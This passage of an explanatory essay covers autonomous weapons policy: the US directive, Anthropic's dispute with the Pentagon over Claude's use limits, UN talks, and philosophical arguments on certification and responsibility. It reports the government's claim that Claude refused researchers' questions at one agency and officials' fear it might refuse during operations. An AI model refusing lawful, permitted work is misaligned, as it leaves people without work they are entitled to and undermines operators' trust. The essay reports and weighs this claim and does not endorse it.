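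The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, uses a similar definition in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

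US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 limits when and where autonomous weapons can operate but does not forbid them. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against fast attacks and do not target people. The directive also requires realistic testing, and new tests if machine learning changes a system.

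### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" clauses into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

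The company argued that current frontier models, the most capable available, are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). This argument against using today's models in such weapons would no longer hold if later models were reliable enough.

On 3 March, Hegseth declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk. Part of the government's case is that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said in remarks reported by Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, similarly argues that a supplier should not have a private veto over lawful operations.

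Voters can't remove a company's executives, which is a reasonable objection to letting companies set military policy, but it doesn't show that autonomous weapons would be safe. A company can also decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, although refusing causes more difficulty once the military depends on it.

The government also argued that Claude's restrictions made it unreliable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Officials feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

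Two courts have reached different results because the Pentagon relied on two laws.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco makes an early ruling for Anthropic. |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declines to suspend a parallel designation under the other law. |
| August | Lin rules that the designation before her was unlawful. |
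| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |
| 18 November | The government asks it to refuse. |

The law in Lin's case requires the supplier to have a bad motive, and the appeals court did not dispute her finding that Anthropic had none. It held that the other law has no such requirement. The majority wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought both laws require malice. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case. A senior Pentagon official still called Anthropic a supply chain risk on 20 November,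 according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Neither court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but two appeals judges raised the problem at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one calling the model "unpredictable" and the other calling it a "black box". They meant this to support the Pentagon's case, but commanders who cannot predict whether a model will follow a lawful order also have reason not to let it choose targets alone. Removing Anthropic's restrictions might make Claude refuse less often, but would not make it better at telling soldiers from civilians.

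### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that five voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

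The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a ban. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but countries including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the final text uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

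The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). This proposal avoids the most obvious drawback of a complete ban, because a system that shoots down missiles could remain legal.

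### Arkin's case for robots that kill fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks that autonomous weapons could eventually save civilian lives. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that a robot can hold fire until it is sure of its target because it does not have to protect itself, and that it does not act out of fear or revenge. He points to a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

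Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that would block any attack that broke the laws of war. It resembles a safety monitor, but its task is much harder because it has to determine whether someone is surrendering or whether the likely civilian deaths are excessive, rather than measure something like the distance to a rack. If the image model wrongly classifies a farmer as a soldier, the governor may allow the attack.

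Adewumi and colleagues similarly object that Riesen, another supporter of autonomous weapons, does not explain whose laws of war a weapon should follow or how anyone would check that it follows them reliably. The problem of checking is serious, but the question of whose laws to follow is less serious than it sounds, because nearly every country has accepted the Geneva Conventions.

Arkin has supported a moratorium until robots are good enough, and he does not claim that current ones are. So his argument counts against a permanent ban more than against a temporary one. He is right to compare robots with actual soldiers, who sometimes commit crimes, rather than with perfect ones.

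A lower error rate might not reduce deaths. Adewumi and colleagues note a concern that leaders may go to war more readily if they can do so without risking soldiers. If a robot killed half as many civilians per attack, but its owner ordered three times as many attacks, civilian deaths would rise by 50 per cent. Remotely piloted drones also spare soldiers, so this concern is not limited to autonomous robots.

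### Cummings's proposal to certify weapons

Missy Cummings, the engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot who called for backup staff after Waymo's San Francisco failure, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) for "meaningful human certification" instead of a requirement that people control each weapon. She reasons that people make poor targeting decisions under pressure, so adding a person may not make an attack safer. She would require rigorous tests showing that a weapon performs at least as well as people do.

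This proposal accounts for the evidence about poor supervision, and it gives manufacturers a standard to meet. Suppose a human crew attacks the wrong target once in 100 engagements. By the $3/n$ rule, a weapon would need about 300 test engagements without a mistake to show that it is no worse, which is feasible on a test range.

An enemy will try to create situations the tests left out, which is a harder problem. If 2 per cent of real engagements are unlike any in the tests, the weapon could still err in all of those and in up to 1 per cent of the others, giving an overall error rate of about 3 per cent, three times the crew's. Certification would work better for a missile-defence system on a ship than for a drone that looks for soldiers in a town.

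Whether to certify weapons individually or ban them all also depends on how good the certifiers are. Suppose manufacturers propose ten weapons. Nine would each do 1 unit of good, and the tenth would do 100 units of harm. If certifiers approve all the good ones and miss the bad one with probability $m$, the expected result is

$$9 - 100m.$$

A ban yields 0, so certification is better only if $m$, the chance that certifiers miss the bad weapon, is below 9 per cent. If that weapon could do 1,000 units of harm, $m$ would have to be below 0.9 per cent. The case for a ban is therefore stronger for weapons that could do enormous damage, even if most of them would work well.

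### Slower action and competitors without limits

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that requiring approval gives the enemy an advantage. If each drone needs approval just before it attacks and an enemy jams the radio link to six out of ten, only four can attack. This leaves at risk the soldiers and civilians whom the other six could have protected.

Designers can partly solve this problem without full autonomy. An operator can approve a particular target while the link still works, and the drone can fly the last part of the route alone. This doesn't help if the target appears after the link has failed. In that case a drone that chooses its own targets still has an advantage, but nobody can correct a mistaken choice.

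A country that gives up autonomous weapons also risks facing an enemy that has not. Suppose two countries each get 3 units if both abstain and 1 if both deploy the weapons, while a country that abstains alone gets 0. The result then depends on what a country gets by deploying alone.

If the weapons are unreliable and sometimes hit their owner's forces, deploying alone might be worth only 2. Let $r$ be the probability that the rival abstains. Abstaining is better when

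$$3r > 2r + (1-r), \quad\text{or}\quad r > \frac{1}{2}.$$

A treaty could help here by making each side more confident that the other will abstain. If the weapons are reliable, however, deploying alone might be worth 4, which would make deploying better for each country whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither deployed. A treaty would then need penalties as well as promises. Countries that want a ban therefore have a reason to agree on one before the weapons become reliable.

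Compliance would be hard to check because a drone that requires human approval can have the same hardware as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. The treaty against anti-personnel mines shows that a ban is possible without the major powers but can be fragile. Supporters negotiated it outside the consensus system in 1997, and more than 160 countries joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave because of the threat from Russia. Farge reports that some observers now want states to consider a separate process for autonomous weapons too.

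The competitive argument is therefore strong against a unilateral ban but weaker against a treaty. It also doesn't justify using a weapon that fails so often that it hurts its own side.

### The responsibility gap

If tests established beyond reasonable doubt that a future weapon made fewer mistakes than the best human crews, Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons would no longer apply, and neither would most of the safety case for human approval. Some philosophers would still object because they think nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths it caused.

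In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias introduced the problem that when a machine that learns during use hurts someone, there may be no one we can fairly blame. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could have predicted and controlled it, but a machine that learns may change in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers who could be responsible.

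- The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could make choices they had not foreseen.
- The commander ordered the mission but did not control the choice of target.
- The aircraft made the choice but can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using fully autonomous weapons is wrong.

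One reply is that commanders already take responsibility for risks they cannot fully control. An officer who orders artillery fire near a village does not know where each shell will land, but answers for the decision to fire. Similarly, a commander who knows that a weapon chooses wrongly once in 1,000 attacks is responsible for accepting that risk. This reply is convincing for weapons with a known error rate, but weaker for failures that nobody could reasonably have expected, which are the cases that worry Matthias.

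Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the main moral issue is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, rather than whether someone is to blame for each death. Society accepts that bridges and medicines sometimes kill people even when everyone has done their job properly. On this view, governments have a duty to regulate the weapons' design and keep the risk low. The comparison is imperfect because people who use a bridge usually benefit from it, while civilians in a war zone may get nothing from the weapon that endangers them.

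Governments could also make the state that uses a weapon liable for any unlawful harm it does. This would help victims get compensation, but it would not identify a guilty person. Putting a human in the loop does not necessarily solve this problem either, because an operator with ten seconds to approve a target may take the blame without having had much control, as in Elish's account of moral crumple zones.

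Even if the responsibility gap is real, it seems wrong to give it absolute priority. Suppose that soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and courts could fairly punish someone for each death, while autonomous weapons would kill 10 and nobody would be to blame. Most civilians would surely prefer the autonomous weapons. A full comparison must also include the later deaths that accountability prevents, because commanders who expect punishment take more care. The gap is therefore a reason to assign liability in advance and to demand a substantial safety advantage before allowing an autonomous weapon. It is a weaker reason to ban a weapon that has such an advantage.

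### Meaningful human control

Campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The phrase suggests that a person should do more than press a button, but governments disagree about how much more. Adewumi and colleagues cite a demanding version from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a person must be able to suspend an attack. That version would rule out any weapon that works with the human out of the loop.

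Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a less restrictive definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions. "Tracking" means that its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, such as the duty not to attack someone who is surrendering. "Tracing" means that at least one person involved in designing or using it understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

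By this definition, a person can approve an attack without having meaningful control. For example, the Patriot operator who put his battery on "ready" in 2003 did not realise that it would fire. A ship's automatic defences might meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot, if a trained officer switched them on where only missiles were likely to approach.

Cummings objects that the idea is too vague to guide engineers. That objection applies more to the slogan than to these two conditions, though "relevant human reasons" is hard to test. A vague legal rule can also still be usable. The laws of war already require commanders to avoid "excessive" civilian harm, and courts and armies have had to work out what that means.

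Greater reliability would help a weapon meet the tracking condition but not the tracing condition, because a weapon can have an excellent record even if nobody who uses it understands its limits. Even a very reliable weapon would therefore still need a user who understands them. This requirement supports a ban on weapons that nobody understands, such as the unpredictable ones the ICRC wants to prohibit, rather than on every weapon that can act without approval.

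The ICRC's other category, weapons that directly target people, has a different justification. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates that person's dignity, even if the machine makes few mistakes. Critics reply that people killed by bombs or artillery shells aren't considered as individuals either, and that people in danger would probably care more about surviving than about dignity. Heyns's supporters can answer that somebody decided to fire the shell at those people, while an autonomous weapon may select a victim whom no human considered. How much weight the dignity argument deserves is a moral question that no safety record can settle, but the argument gives no reason to forbid a machine that shoots down missiles.
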